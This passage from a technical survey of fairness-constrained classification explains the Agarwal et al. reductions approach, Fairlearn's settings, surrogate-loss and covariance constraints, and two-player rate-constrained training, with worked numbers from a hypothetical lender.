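The paper treats this as a game between two players. The learner chooses Q to make L small, and the other player chooses multipliers that sum to at most B to make L large. If the learner violates a constraint, the second player raises L by setting that constraint's multiplier to B and the others to zero. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

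The algorithm approaches this point in rounds, using a running score θₖ for each row that starts at zero.

1. Convert the scores into multipliers, λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where the sum runs over all rows.
2. Train the classifier h that minimises L at these multipliers.
3. Add η × (row k of Mμ(h) − cₖ) to each score, where η is the learning rate. The score of a violated row rises, and the score of a satisfied row falls.
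4. Average all the classifiers so far into one mixture, and average the multipliers too. Stop if neither player could gain more than a tolerance ν by departing from its average.

Step 3 is the exponentiated-gradient update, which Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997. The averaging follows a 1996 argument by Freund and Schapire, who showed that average play converges to the solution of such a game even if play keeps oscillating from round to round.

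### The cost of each label

Step 2 is an ordinary cost-sensitive problem, because at fixed multipliers L is a sum over training examples. The cost C⁰ of rejecting an applicant is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. For demographic parity, the cost C¹ of accepting is 1 if the applicant would default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment δ that depends on the group:

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (λ_a + λ_b).

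Here p_a is group a's share of the population, and λ_a is the multiplier on "group a is above the mean" minus the multiplier on "group a is below the mean". The first term penalizes the lender for raising group a's selection rate, and the second accounts for each acceptance's effect on the overall rate. Group b's adjustment has the same form. With two equal groups, δ_a = λ_a − λ_b and δ_b = −δ_a.

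The lender now breaks even at δ_a = 0.2, where accepting and rejecting someone from group a's middle band both have an expected cost of 0.6. Above 0.2, the learner rejects the whole band.

For equalized odds, the adjustment also depends on the true label y:

δ_(a,y) = λ_(a,y)/p_(a,y) − (λ_(a,y) + λ_(b,y))/p_y,

where p_(a,y) is the share of all applicants who are in group a and have label y, and p_y is the share who have label y. The best mixture under equalized odds randomises in both middle bands, so the adjustments must make the lender indifferent in both. Solving these two conditions gives adjustments of about −0.50 for repayers in group a, 1.26 for defaulters in a, 0.83 for repayers in b and −0.74 for defaulters in b.

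The conversion from costs to weights, |C⁰ − C¹|, gives the numbers that the training algorithm receives.

| Training example | Weight, demographic parity | Weight, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 0.8 | 1.50 |
| Group a, would default | 1.2 | 2.26 |
| Group b, would repay | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Group b, would default | 0.8 | 0.26 |

In the demographic parity column, the 24 repayers in group a's middle band contribute a total weight of 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 for accepting, and the 16 defaulters contribute 16 × 1.2 = 19.2 against.

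An adjustment above 1 changes labels as well as weights. An attribute-blind lender starts accepting the bottom band only when δ_a exceeds 1.2. At that point, rejecting a repayer in group a costs 1 and accepting one costs 1.2, so the training target becomes 0, with a weight of 0.2. Similarly, a defaulter in group b gets a target of 1. Kamiran and Calders's massaging also changed labels, but only once, before training.

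Kamiran and Calders's reweighing method is a special case of the reduction. They designed its weights for demographic parity, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the weights belong to the equalized-odds family. Reweighing therefore amounts to a single guess at the multipliers, while the reduction updates them repeatedly.

For example, suppose the attribute-aware lender sets ε = 0.10, B = 1 and η = 1. In round 1 the four multipliers are equal and cancel, so the adjustment is 0 and the learner returns the original rule. That rule violates two of the rows, which raises the adjustment to 0.16 in round 2. This is still below 0.2, so the learner returns the original rule again. In round 3 the adjustment reaches 0.30, and the learner returns a rule that rejects group a's middle band. The new rule has no gap, so the multipliers slowly fall, and the original rule returns in round 15. Over many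 more rounds, each rule makes up half of the average, which is the mixture with 53 expected errors.

### Where the method loses exactness

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned mixture has an error rate of at most

best error rate + 2ν + sampling error,

and that row k of its constraints is at most

cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/B + sampling error.

"Best" means the best mixture of models from the chosen family that meets the constraints on the true population. If every linear rule is poor, a learner restricted to linear rules is guaranteed only a poor rule.

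For most model families, the sampling error in each average falls with the square root of the number of training examples in its event, so a group of 25 has twice the error of a group of 100. Equalized odds divides the groups further, and its smallest event in the lender's data contains only the 36 defaulters in group a. A small group can therefore have a much larger gap in deployment than in training, even if the overall error rate is well estimated.

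The constants in the theorem are also large. For demographic parity on the lender's 200 applicants, the sampling allowance at 95% confidence is about 1.2, excluding any allowance for the flexibility of the model family. With two equal groups, a group's selection rate can differ from the mean by at most 0.5, so the guarantee rules nothing out. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the allowance falls to about 0.12. A developer would learn more from measuring the gap on held-out data.

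The bound B creates a second loss. If the multipliers cannot rise high enough, violating the constraint may remain optimal for the learner despite the penalty. The attribute-aware lender needs multipliers that sum to 0.2 to reach parity. With B = 0.1, the original rule would stay optimal however long the algorithm ran. Any B above 0.2 is enough for this lender, but the theorem has to cover every population. At B = 10, it still allows an extra violation of about 0.1.

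The tolerance ν can add up to 2ν to the error rate. At ν = 0.01 that is four errors in 200, half as many as full parity adds in the example. Making ν smaller or B larger takes more rounds. For demographic parity, the algorithm provably needs at most 16B² ln(2G + 1)/ν² rounds, where G is the number of groups. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is about 26 million rounds, each of which trains a classifier. Real runs are far shorter, so the developer has to rely on the tolerance measured when the algorithm stops rather than on the worst-case count.

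The theorem does not cover the last loss, which comes from the learner itself. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the classifier with the lowest weighted 0-1 error, but Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees in their experiments, and these minimise surrogate losses. Step 3 still computes the training gap from the classifier's actual decisions, so the measured gap is exact, but a more accurate classifier with the same gap may exist. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the convergence proof to a learner that misses the minimum by up to τ, which adds τ to the final tolerance. This helps only if τ can be estimated, which is usually hard for logistic regression on real data.

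The lender's data happen to suit logistic regression. The log-odds of repayment in the three bands are evenly spaced (2.20, 0.41 and −1.39), so a model with one coefficient for the band number and one for the group fits the reweighted data exactly. Using the surrogate loss therefore doesn't worsen the result in this example.

### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using 75% of each for training and 25% for testing.

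| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

They ran it with limits ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and compared it with an unconstrained classifier and with the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which changes a trained model's outputs. For demographic parity, they also compared it with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing and relabelling.

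The reduction matched or beat the other methods on the test data, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced a classifier that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighing traded off error and disparity efficiently but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing reduced disparities to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a similar disparity. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, although errors rose more on the Dutch census data.

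Two features of the experiments limit what a developer can learn from these results. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute at prediction time, because post-processing needs it. That made the comparison even, but it didn't test one of the reduction's main advantages, which is that it can train a classifier that doesn't use the attribute. They also measured disparity as the largest deviation from the overall mean, so the gap between two groups could be up to twice the plotted value.

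### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The reduction has since become a standard baseline. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) observe in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often test new methods against a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and ignore more recent work. Outperforming the reduction is therefore weak evidence that a new method is the best available.

Boubekraoui and colleagues ran the original algorithm on Adult, COMPAS and German credit with logistic regression as the learner. For each dataset, they plotted F1, a score that combines precision and the true-positive rate, against each of three fairness measures. In each of the nine plots, they identified the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on both axes. The equalized-odds version was on eight of the nine fronts and the demographic-parity version on six. Plain logistic regression was on all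 nine because of its higher F1, which makes the other two counts less impressive. On Adult, the demographic-parity version made both error-rate measures worse than they were without a constraint.

Boubekraoui and colleagues' own variant, which imposes demographic parity and equalized odds together, reached seven fronts. It depends on slack in the constraints. In the lender's population, if both groups have a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F, their selection rates are 0.64T + 0.36F and 0.39T + 0.61F, which differ by 0.25(T − F). Both criteria can hold exactly only if T = F, which means that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. The best such rule accepts everyone and makes 97 errors. With some slack, the combination can still be useful. They found that it reduced all three measures on all three datasets, though generally by slightly less than the version designed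 for each measure.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods, including the reduction, on four datasets. They did so mainly after replacing the training records with synthetic ones that satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the reduction kept accuracy close to that of the unconstrained model but narrowed fairness gaps less than the best pre-processing and post-processing methods.

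That ranking may partly reflect the test conditions. In the main experiments, the post-processing methods could use real held-out records for tuning, while the reduction learned from synthetic ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also say their findings depend on the hyperparameter settings they used, and a developer can tighten the reduction's limit to get a smaller gap. I would not conclude from these two studies that the reduction is generally better or worse than the alternatives.

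### Fairlearn

Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, a Python library. Up to version 0.2, the library contained only the exponentiated-gradient method. According to piwheels' *fairlearn* release list, version 0.2 came out in June 2018 and version 0.14.0 on June 7, 2026. IBM's AIF360 toolkit uses the same code, according to its notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*.

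A developer passes Fairlearn a learning algorithm, a fairness criterion and the training data with the protected attribute. The library's *Mitigations* page lists six criteria: demographic parity, equalized odds, true-positive parity, false-positive parity, equal error rates and bounded group loss, which caps the average loss in each group. According to the same page, driving a fairness metric towards zero "does not mean that the results are fair".

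Unlike the original algorithm, Fairlearn by default solves the game exactly over the classifiers trained so far after each round. In the lender's run, both necessary rules have appeared by round 3, so this step finds the half-and-half mixture without waiting for the averages to settle. By default, Fairlearn runs at most 50 rounds.

Since version 0.5.0, Fairlearn's `eps` parameter has set only the bound on the multipliers, although its name suggests the permitted gap. The permitted gap is a separate setting on the criterion, with a default of 0.01, and is measured against the overall mean. Fairlearn's older guide, *Mitigation*, warns that the difference between two groups can be twice the permitted gap.

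Fairlearn's option to limit a ratio also compares each group with the overall mean. A lender who wants to meet the four-fifths rule might set the ratio to 0.8. With two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of 0.50, Fairlearn would then accept rates of 0.40 and 0.60, whose ratio is only 0.67. Setting the ratio to the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, guarantees a ratio of at least four-fifths between any two groups.

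Fairlearn can also apply a criterion separately within levels of another feature, such as income. A rule can then satisfy the criterion despite a large overall gap between groups. If the lender controls for the repayment band, the original rule satisfies demographic parity because it treats everyone in a band alike. The guide advises caution because past discrimination may be why income differs between groups.

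The reductions cover binary classification and regression. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended Fairlearn's code to handle more than two classes and tested their version on seven datasets. It improved fairness on all seven when the learner was logistic regression, but a competing pre-processing method did best with random forests.

The reduction can change a classifier only by retraining it with new weights on the examples, which is an obstacle for some newer models, such as tabular foundation models. These are large pretrained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without any training on that table. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that existing fairness methods do not carry over easily to such models, and build fairness into the pretraining instead.

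### Objections to random decisions

A mixed classifier can give the same person different answers at different times. Fairlearn's documentation notes this and explains that many fairness definitions require randomisation. This is a problem for a lender because rejected applicants can reapply. Under the rule with a gap of 0.20, each member of group a's middle band has a 50% chance of acceptance. Someone who applies three times, with a fresh draw each time, has an 87.5% chance of getting the loan at least once. If all 40 people in the band keep applying until they succeed, group a's selection rate returns to 0.80 and the gap to 0.40.

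The lender also cannot tell a rejected applicant why another with an identical file got the loan. This conflicts with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated the same. A defender of the rule could reply that the lender knows nothing that distinguishes these 40 people, so if it may accept only 20, any selection is arbitrary, and a lottery at least gives them equal chances.

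The number of applicants whose decisions are left to chance depends on the model. When the learner can choose any rule, the classifiers in the optimal mixture disagree only about applicants for whom accepting and rejecting have the same cost. In the example, these applicants make up one band, but with a finely graded score there could be almost none. When the learner is restricted to a family such as linear rules, two classifiers can have the same total cost and still disagree about many applicants. Fairlearn stores the component classifiers and their probabilities, so a developer can count the applicants they disagree about before deployment.

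Agarwal and colleagues propose grid search for users who prefer a deterministic classifier, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the fairness constraint. The developer trains one classifier for each of a range of multipliers and keeps the one with the preferred trade-off. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity, because δ_a determines δ_b, and two for equalized odds. In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but it performed very similarly to the full algorithm on the test data.

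However, grid search cannot reach every trade-off. As with Menon and Williamson's λ, no value of δ_a singles out a rule with a gap of 0.20. The search also requires much more computation as the number of groups grows. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Trying 20 values per dimension means training 8,000 classifiers for demographic parity and 64 million for equalized odds.

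Taking a majority vote of the mixture also removes the randomness, but it can break the constraint. To have a gap of 0.30, the lender uses the original rule three-quarters of the time, so the majority vote is always the original rule, which has a gap of 0.40.

A developer can instead keep the mixture and fix each person's random draw, for example by computing it from a permanent customer number. Repeat applications then get the same answer, and the gap stays close to its intended value if the group is large. But two applicants with identical finances can still get different answers because their customer numbers differ.

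## 2018 to 2019: the same constraint written with different loss functions

The reduction measures gaps by counting actual decisions, but it has to train a new classifier each time the multipliers change. A developer who wants to train one model in one run needs a constraint that a numerical optimiser can handle. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) wrote the criterion as an equality between two average losses and left the choice of loss open.

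### Fairness as an equality of losses

Let L_a(f) be the average loss of a model f over some chosen part of group a, and L_b(f) its average loss over the same part of group b. The model is ε-fair if

|L_a(f) − L_b(f)| ≤ ε.

The ε is slack. The criterion depends on whom the averages cover and what the loss charges for. The lender's original rule gives these values:

| Criterion | People averaged over | Loss of 1 for | Group a | Group b | Gap |
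|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | An acceptance | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| False-positive parity | Those who would default | A wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Equal opportunity | Those who would repay | A wrong label | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Equalized odds | Repayers and defaulters, separately | A wrong label | 0.06 and 0.56 | 0.31 and 0.21 | 0.25 and 0.34 |
| Equal error rates | Everyone | A wrong label | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

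With the ordinary 0-1 loss averaged over everyone, the constraint requires equal error rates, which the lender almost satisfies already. To get demographic parity, the developer needs a loss that ignores the true label.

Donini and colleagues worked mainly with equal opportunity and noted that their definition extends to equalized odds. A referee added in the published NIPS reviews (2018) that it extends only to criteria based on conditional probabilities. That condition is still too broad, because precision is also a conditional probability but does not fit this form.

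Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended the definition to numerical outcomes, such as grades, and numerical attributes, such as income. They divide both into bins and, within each outcome bin, compare the average loss between every pair of attribute bins. With two outcome bins, two groups and the 0-1 loss, this gives equalized odds. Their definition limits the average of all the differences, including each group's difference from itself, which is zero. The lender's gaps of 0.25 and 0.34 therefore count as an unfairness of only 0.15. Their training problem limits the sum instead, which is 1.18. ε is not the permitted gap between two groups in either version.

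They tested the method on the grades of 5,000 university students, with gender as the protected attribute and the outcome divided into ten bins. For a kernel model that did not use gender to make predictions, the constraint reduced unfairness from 0.12 to 0.06 and raised the average percentage error from 13.7 to 14.1. With 20 bins, unfairness fell to 0.03 but the error rose to 22.4.

### Three losses in the same constraint

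Suppose the lender's score f is twice the repayment probability minus 1, so that the bands score 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, and the lender accepts anyone who scores above zero. Equal opportunity depends only on the applicants who repay.

| Loss for a repayer | Top, middle, bottom band | Average in a | Average in b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1: 1 if f ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.063 | 0.308 | 0.245 |
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − f) | 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.513 | 0.908 | 0.395 |
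| Linear: (1 − f)/2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.454 | 0.198 |

The hinge loss is twice the linear loss here because no score exceeds 1. Above 1, the hinge loss stays at zero but the linear loss becomes negative, so under the linear loss one very high score can offset several rejections.

The 0-1 version is the true criterion, but it has no useful gradient for an optimiser. The hinge loss suits the objective but not the constraint, because the constraint subtracts one group's loss from the other's and the result is usually not convex. With the linear loss, the difference is linear in the scores. Donini and colleagues therefore use the hinge loss in the objective and the linear loss in the constraint. They use "relaxation" to mean both this surrogate and the slack ε.

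Their argument assumes that the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. That is true of the standard formula, but the one they print, max(0, (1 − yf)/2) with labels y of 1 and −1, gives a loss of only about 0.5 for a barely misclassified example, where the 0-1 loss is 1.

### From the linear loss to a covariance

Subtracting one average linear loss from another cancels the constants and leaves half the difference in mean scores. For demographic parity, the linear version of "1 for an acceptance" is (1 + f)/2, averaged over everyone in each group. The lender's mean scores are 0.28 in group a and −0.22 in group b, so the linear gap is 0.25.

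Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, had reached the same constraint by limiting the covariance between group membership and the score. Let z be 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and let p be group a's share of the N applicants. Each member of a then contributes (1 − p)f to the covariance and each member of b contributes −pf. Adding these up gives

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − p) f(xᵢ) = p(1 − p) × (mean score in a − mean score in b).

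The covariance is therefore 2p(1 − p) times the linear gap, or 0.125 for the lender. The two constraints are identical when the limit is zero, but at any other limit, how they compare depends on the group sizes. When one group is a tenth of the population, p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the same covariance limit allows nearly three times the difference in mean scores.

Zafar and colleagues wanted a convex substitute for the four-fifths ratio. On census income data and bank marketing data, models with a lower covariance had a better ratio, but Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this relation is "only empirically observed". They also state that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough training set, which is not true in general. If the lender adds 1 to every score, it accepts everyone, so the selection rates are equal, but the covariance is still 0.125.

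Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, noted that the threshold drops out of this constraint. They derived it by replacing the accept-or-reject step with straight-line bounds. If every score lies between −M and M, those bounds give

selection rate in a − selection rate in b ≤ 1 + (mean score in a − mean score in b)/M.

Equal mean scores therefore guarantee a gap of at most 1, which every classifier satisfies. Olfat and Aswani call the constraint "fairly weak" and add another that brings the variances of the two groups' scores closer together. The extra constraint is not convex, so they solve a sequence of convex approximations. Oneto and Chiappa note more generally that matching a few summary statistics can leave the full score distributions quite different.

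### One condition on the weights

A kernel method turns an applicant's features x into a longer list φ(x), possibly infinite, and scores the applicant with a weighted sum, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. The mean score of the repayers in group a is then ⟨w, u_a⟩, where u_a is their average φ(x). With u = u_a − u_b, the linear gap for equal opportunity is ½|⟨w, u⟩|, and the constraint is

|⟨w, u⟩| ≤ 2ε.

Donini and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which makes no difference at ε = 0, the setting in their main experiments. When ε = 0, the weights must be perpendicular to u. This is a single linear equation, however many applicants and features there are, and standard solvers for support vector machines (SVMs) can include it.

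For an ordinary linear model, the developer can enforce the equation by transforming the features. Solving it for one weight, wᵢ, removes feature i and changes every other feature j to xⱼ − xᵢuⱼ/uᵢ. Suppose the lender's features are the band number (2, 1 or 0) and an indicator for group a. Repayers have an average band of 1.50 in group a and 0.92 in group b, so u is (0.58, 1). Removing the indicator leaves one feature, the band number with 0.58 subtracted for members of group a. Any linear model that uses this feature has a linear gap of zero. To satisfy the equation, an attribute-blind lender with the band number as its only feature would have to give it a weight of zero and treat everyone alike.

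### What a small linear gap guarantees

Donini and colleagues prove that their approach is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data the trained model approaches the best fair one. Let B(n) bound the difference between an average loss in a sample of n people and in the population. The developer trains with a permitted gap of ε + B(n_a) + B(n_b), where n_a and n_b are the numbers of repayers in the two groups. With high probability, the model's loss is then at most 2B(n) above that of the best ε-fair model, and its gap in the population is at most

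ε + 2B(n_a) + 2B(n_b).

For kernel models of limited size, B(n) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. At exactly 1/√n, the lender's 64 and 39 repayers would add 0.57 to the permitted gap. More importantly, the theorem applies to whichever loss is in the constraint. With the linear loss, more data brings the linear gap within its limit, but not necessarily the true gap.

To connect the two gaps, Donini and colleagues define a quantity Δ̂. For each group, they average sign(f) − f over the repayers, where sign(f) is 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. Δ̂ is half the sum of the two averages' absolute values, and on the training data

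true gap ≤ linear gap + Δ̂.

A small linear gap therefore implies a small true gap if Δ̂ is also small. But calculating Δ̂ requires the finished model's score and decision for every repayer, and a developer who has those can count the true gap directly. For example, if the lender uses the adjusted band number and accepts anyone above 0.25, the decisions are the same as the original ones, the linear gap is zero, and the true gap and Δ̂ are both 0.245. The bound is correct but provides no information beyond the direct count. The general version by Oneto and colleagues assumes that the true unfairness exceeds the linear unfairness by at most Δ̂, which is already the conclusion.

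If Δ̂ is small on many datasets, one could still argue that the method will probably work on similar ones. Donini and colleagues report values of 0.03 to 0.06 on five real datasets. These are small compared with the gaps of an unconstrained SVM, but similar to the gaps their own method left. Later researchers ran harder tests of the linear constraint and found cases where it fails.

### The 2018 experiments

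The five datasets were COMPAS, Adult, German credit, one on heart arrhythmia and one on drug use. Donini and colleagues kept only datasets on which an SVM had a true-positive gap above 0.1. The table gives accuracy and then the gap on test data for kernel models that use the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | SVM without a constraint | Post-processing | Linear constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79, 0.14 | 0.74, 0.07 | 0.79, 0.03 |
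| COMPAS | 0.76, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.08 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.84, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.01 |
| German credit | 0.74, 0.12 | 0.71, 0.11 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Drug use | 0.82, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.07 |

The constraint removed more than half of the gap on every dataset and reduced accuracy by at most three points. Part of the improvement could have come from tuning, because the experimenters chose the settings with the smallest gap among those with nearly the best accuracy. To check this, they tuned an unconstrained SVM the same way, and its gaps were still 0.10 to 0.38.

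The comparison with Hardt, Price and Srebro's post-processing is harder to trust. Adult's test set has over 16,000 people, so a remaining gap of 0.11 is surprising for a method that left no statistically detectable disparity in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. The experiment also didn't include strong non-linear methods for comparison. One NIPS referee suspected that a method that tackled the non-convex problem directly, for example with decision forests, could achieve both higher accuracy and a smaller gap.

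### True rates for the multipliers, surrogates for the model

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows how to train with surrogates and still constrain the true rates. Training is a game between a learner and a second player who sets the multipliers. The learner uses surrogates because it needs gradients, which the true rates can't supply. The second player needs only the size of each violation to update the multipliers, and this can be computed by counting the model's decisions.

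Let g₀ be the training loss, gᵢ the amount by which the model exceeds limit i, and g̃ᵢ a smooth upper bound on gᵢ, called a proxy. The learner chooses the model to minimise

λ₀g₀ + Σ λᵢg̃ᵢ,

while the multiplier player chooses the λs, which are non-negative and sum to 1, to maximise

Σ λᵢgᵢ.

Weight moves to any constraint whose limit the model breaks. If the model is safely within every limit, weight moves to λ₀ and the learner mainly minimizes the training loss.

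Agarwal and colleagues' game is zero-sum because both players use the same function, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In Cotter and colleagues' game, the functions differ, so if the learner lowers a proxy without changing anyone's decision, it gains and the multiplier player loses nothing. A Nash equilibrium, where neither player benefits from changing strategy alone, is generally hard to compute in a non-zero-sum game, so Cotter and colleagues use a weaker condition. It requires that, over the whole run, the learner could not have done much better with any single fixed model, and the multiplier player could not have done much better with any fixed substitution, such as moving all the weight it put on one constraint to another.

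Checking for substitutions complicates the multiplier updates, because each one requires an eigenvector calculation. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) proved that a simpler version also converges, though at a slower guaranteed rate. In that version, the multiplier player only has to do nearly as well as the best fixed multipliers.

The result is a mixture of models saved during training, so the method relaxes the problem by mixing models as well as by using surrogates. The theorem limits the mixture's expected violation of the true constraints and guarantees that its training loss is close to, or below, that of the best model that satisfies the proxies. The proxies are upper bounds, so fewer models satisfy them than satisfy the true constraints. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the overall guarantee is no better than if both players had used proxies,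 but they expect an advantage in practice because the true constraints exclude fewer good models.

The guarantee can be empty when the gap is limited in both directions. With the hinge loss, the proxy for group a's selection rate minus group b's is the average of max(0, 1 + f) in group a, plus the average of max(0, 1 − f) in group b, minus 1. On the lender's scores this proxy is 1.50, although the true gap is 0.40, and the proxy for the opposite direction is 0.50. The two proxies add up to at least 2 for any scores, so no model can satisfy both limits unless the permitted gap is 1 or more. With a smaller permitted gap, training may still work because the multipliers follow the true gap, but the theorem compares the result with models that satisfy both proxy limits, and there are none. The convergence proof also assumes a convex training loss and convex proxies, so it does not cover neural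 networks trained in the usual way.

### How few models to mix

A mixture of hundreds of neural networks would be impractical, but Cotter and colleagues prove that m + 1 models are enough for m constraints. After training, the developer measures each saved model's error and true constraint violations, then solves a small linear programme for the best mixing probabilities. An optimal corner solution uses at most one more model than the number of constraints that hold with equality. With a permitted gap of 0.10, the lender's gap can reach the limit in only one direction, so two models suffice, as in the earlier mixture with 55 expected errors.

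They tested this on Adult with linear models and four constraints. The true-positive rates of women, men, black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows test results for the two groups that fell short without constraints.

| Method | Models mixed | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge surrogates for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
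| The same, after the linear programme | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rates for the multipliers | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| The same, after the linear programme | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With surrogates for both players, the model overshot the target by a wide margin and made more errors. This fits the algebra, because a hinge bound overstates the overall rate and understates the group's, so the group's true rate must be well above the overall rate before the surrogate constraint holds. With true rates for the multipliers, the three-model mixture had the same error as the unconstrained model.

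That mixture met the 95% limits on the training data but narrowly missed two of them on the test data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) addresses such misses by giving the players different data. The learner fits the model on the training set, and the other player sets the multipliers from violations on a separate validation set.

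### Rate constraints with differential privacy

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) combined rate constraints with differential privacy. The usual private training method caps each person's contribution to the gradient and then adds noise. This method can't be applied directly to a constraint on a group's selection rate, because each person's effect on the constraint depends on everyone else in the group.

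The algorithm divides the data into non-overlapping groups. At each step, it draws a random batch of people and adds up the model's predicted probabilities for each group and label. Each person belongs to one group and has probabilities that sum to 1, so adding or removing a person changes these totals by at most 1 combined. The algorithm adds random noise to the totals and uses the noisy values to update both the model and the multipliers. Using the noisy totals twice does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but the model's gradient needs its own noise.

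The noise matters most for small groups. With a privacy budget of 0.1 per step, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is 14 percentage points for a group with 100 people in the batch, and 1.4 points for a group with 1,000. Yaghini and colleagues allow some slack in every constraint because exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy.

The method also loses part of what Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan gained, because its totals contain probabilities instead of decisions, so the multipliers follow a surrogate gap. A sharper probability function brings the surrogate closer to the true rate. A developer could count decisions with the same amount of noise, but releasing those counts as well would use more of the privacy budget.

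Privacy and fairness can both reduce accuracy. On four standard benchmarks, Yaghini and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy, fairness and privacy than the best earlier private method. They also applied their algorithm to a neural network for face images and to an employment dataset with 18 subgroup constraints. Unlike the earlier method, which controls fairness through a penalty weight, theirs lets the developer set the permitted gap directly, though during training it limits the gap in noisy average probabilities.

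## Which criteria fit the common form and which do not

A fairness criterion fits the common form if the analyst can list the people in each average before choosing a classifier. True-positive rates meet this condition, but precision does not, because it is an average over the people the classifier accepts.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) made the test precise in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*. They call a group's rate linear if it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of selection rates over fixed subsets of the group. A linear-fractional rate is one such sum divided by another. The table applies this distinction to the lender's original rule.

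| Rate | People averaged over | Group a | Group b | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone | 0.80 | 0.40 | Linear |
| True-positive rate | Those who would repay | 0.94 | 0.69 | Linear |
| False-positive rate | Those who would default | 0.56 | 0.21 | Linear |
| Accuracy | Everyone | 0.76 | 0.75 | Linear |
| Precision | Those accepted | 0.75 | 0.675 | Linear-fractional |
| False-omission rate (share who would repay) | Those rejected | 0.20 | 0.20 | Linear-fractional |

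Accuracy fits the common form because it is a weighted sum of rates that fit. It equals the group's share of defaulters, plus its share of repayers times the true-positive rate, minus its share of defaulters times the false-positive rate. For group a, this is 0.36 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.76. The selection rate within a fixed category, such as one income bracket, also fits.

### Caps on each group's loss

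The common form also covers criteria that don't require equality across groups. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) studies bounded group loss, which caps each group's average loss and is also available in Fairlearn.

A cap on error rates and a parity requirement can lead to different decisions. The lender's error rate is 24% in group a and 25% in group b, and no rule based on the bands can get b below 25%. The original rule therefore already meets a cap of 25%. To equalise the two rates, however, the lender has to make more mistakes in group a. The smallest increase comes from turning down 5 of that group's 40 middle-band applicants at random, which adds one expected error and helps nobody in group b.

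In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) object to equalising error rates and instead minimise the error rate of the worst-off group. Each group's error rate is then no higher than it would be under any model from the same family that equalises error rates. Their algorithm gives each group a single weight, raises that weight while the group's error is high, and retrains the learner on the new weights. The groups may overlap, and the finished model doesn't need the protected attribute.

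A second version minimises overall error under a cap on group error. For two groups and a tolerance of 0.01, the number of rounds proven to be enough is about 3,500 for the first version and 250 billion for the second, so a developer would again have to rely on measured convergence. A cap can also be impossible to meet. For example, no reweighting can bring the lender's errors in group b down to 20%. In such a case, *Fair Regression* recommends collecting more data or better features for that group.

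### Mixing breaks predictive parity

Suppose the lender accepts only the top band. Precision is then 0.9 in both groups, so predictive parity holds. It also holds if the lender accepts only the middle band, where precision is 0.6 in both groups. Now suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between these two rules.

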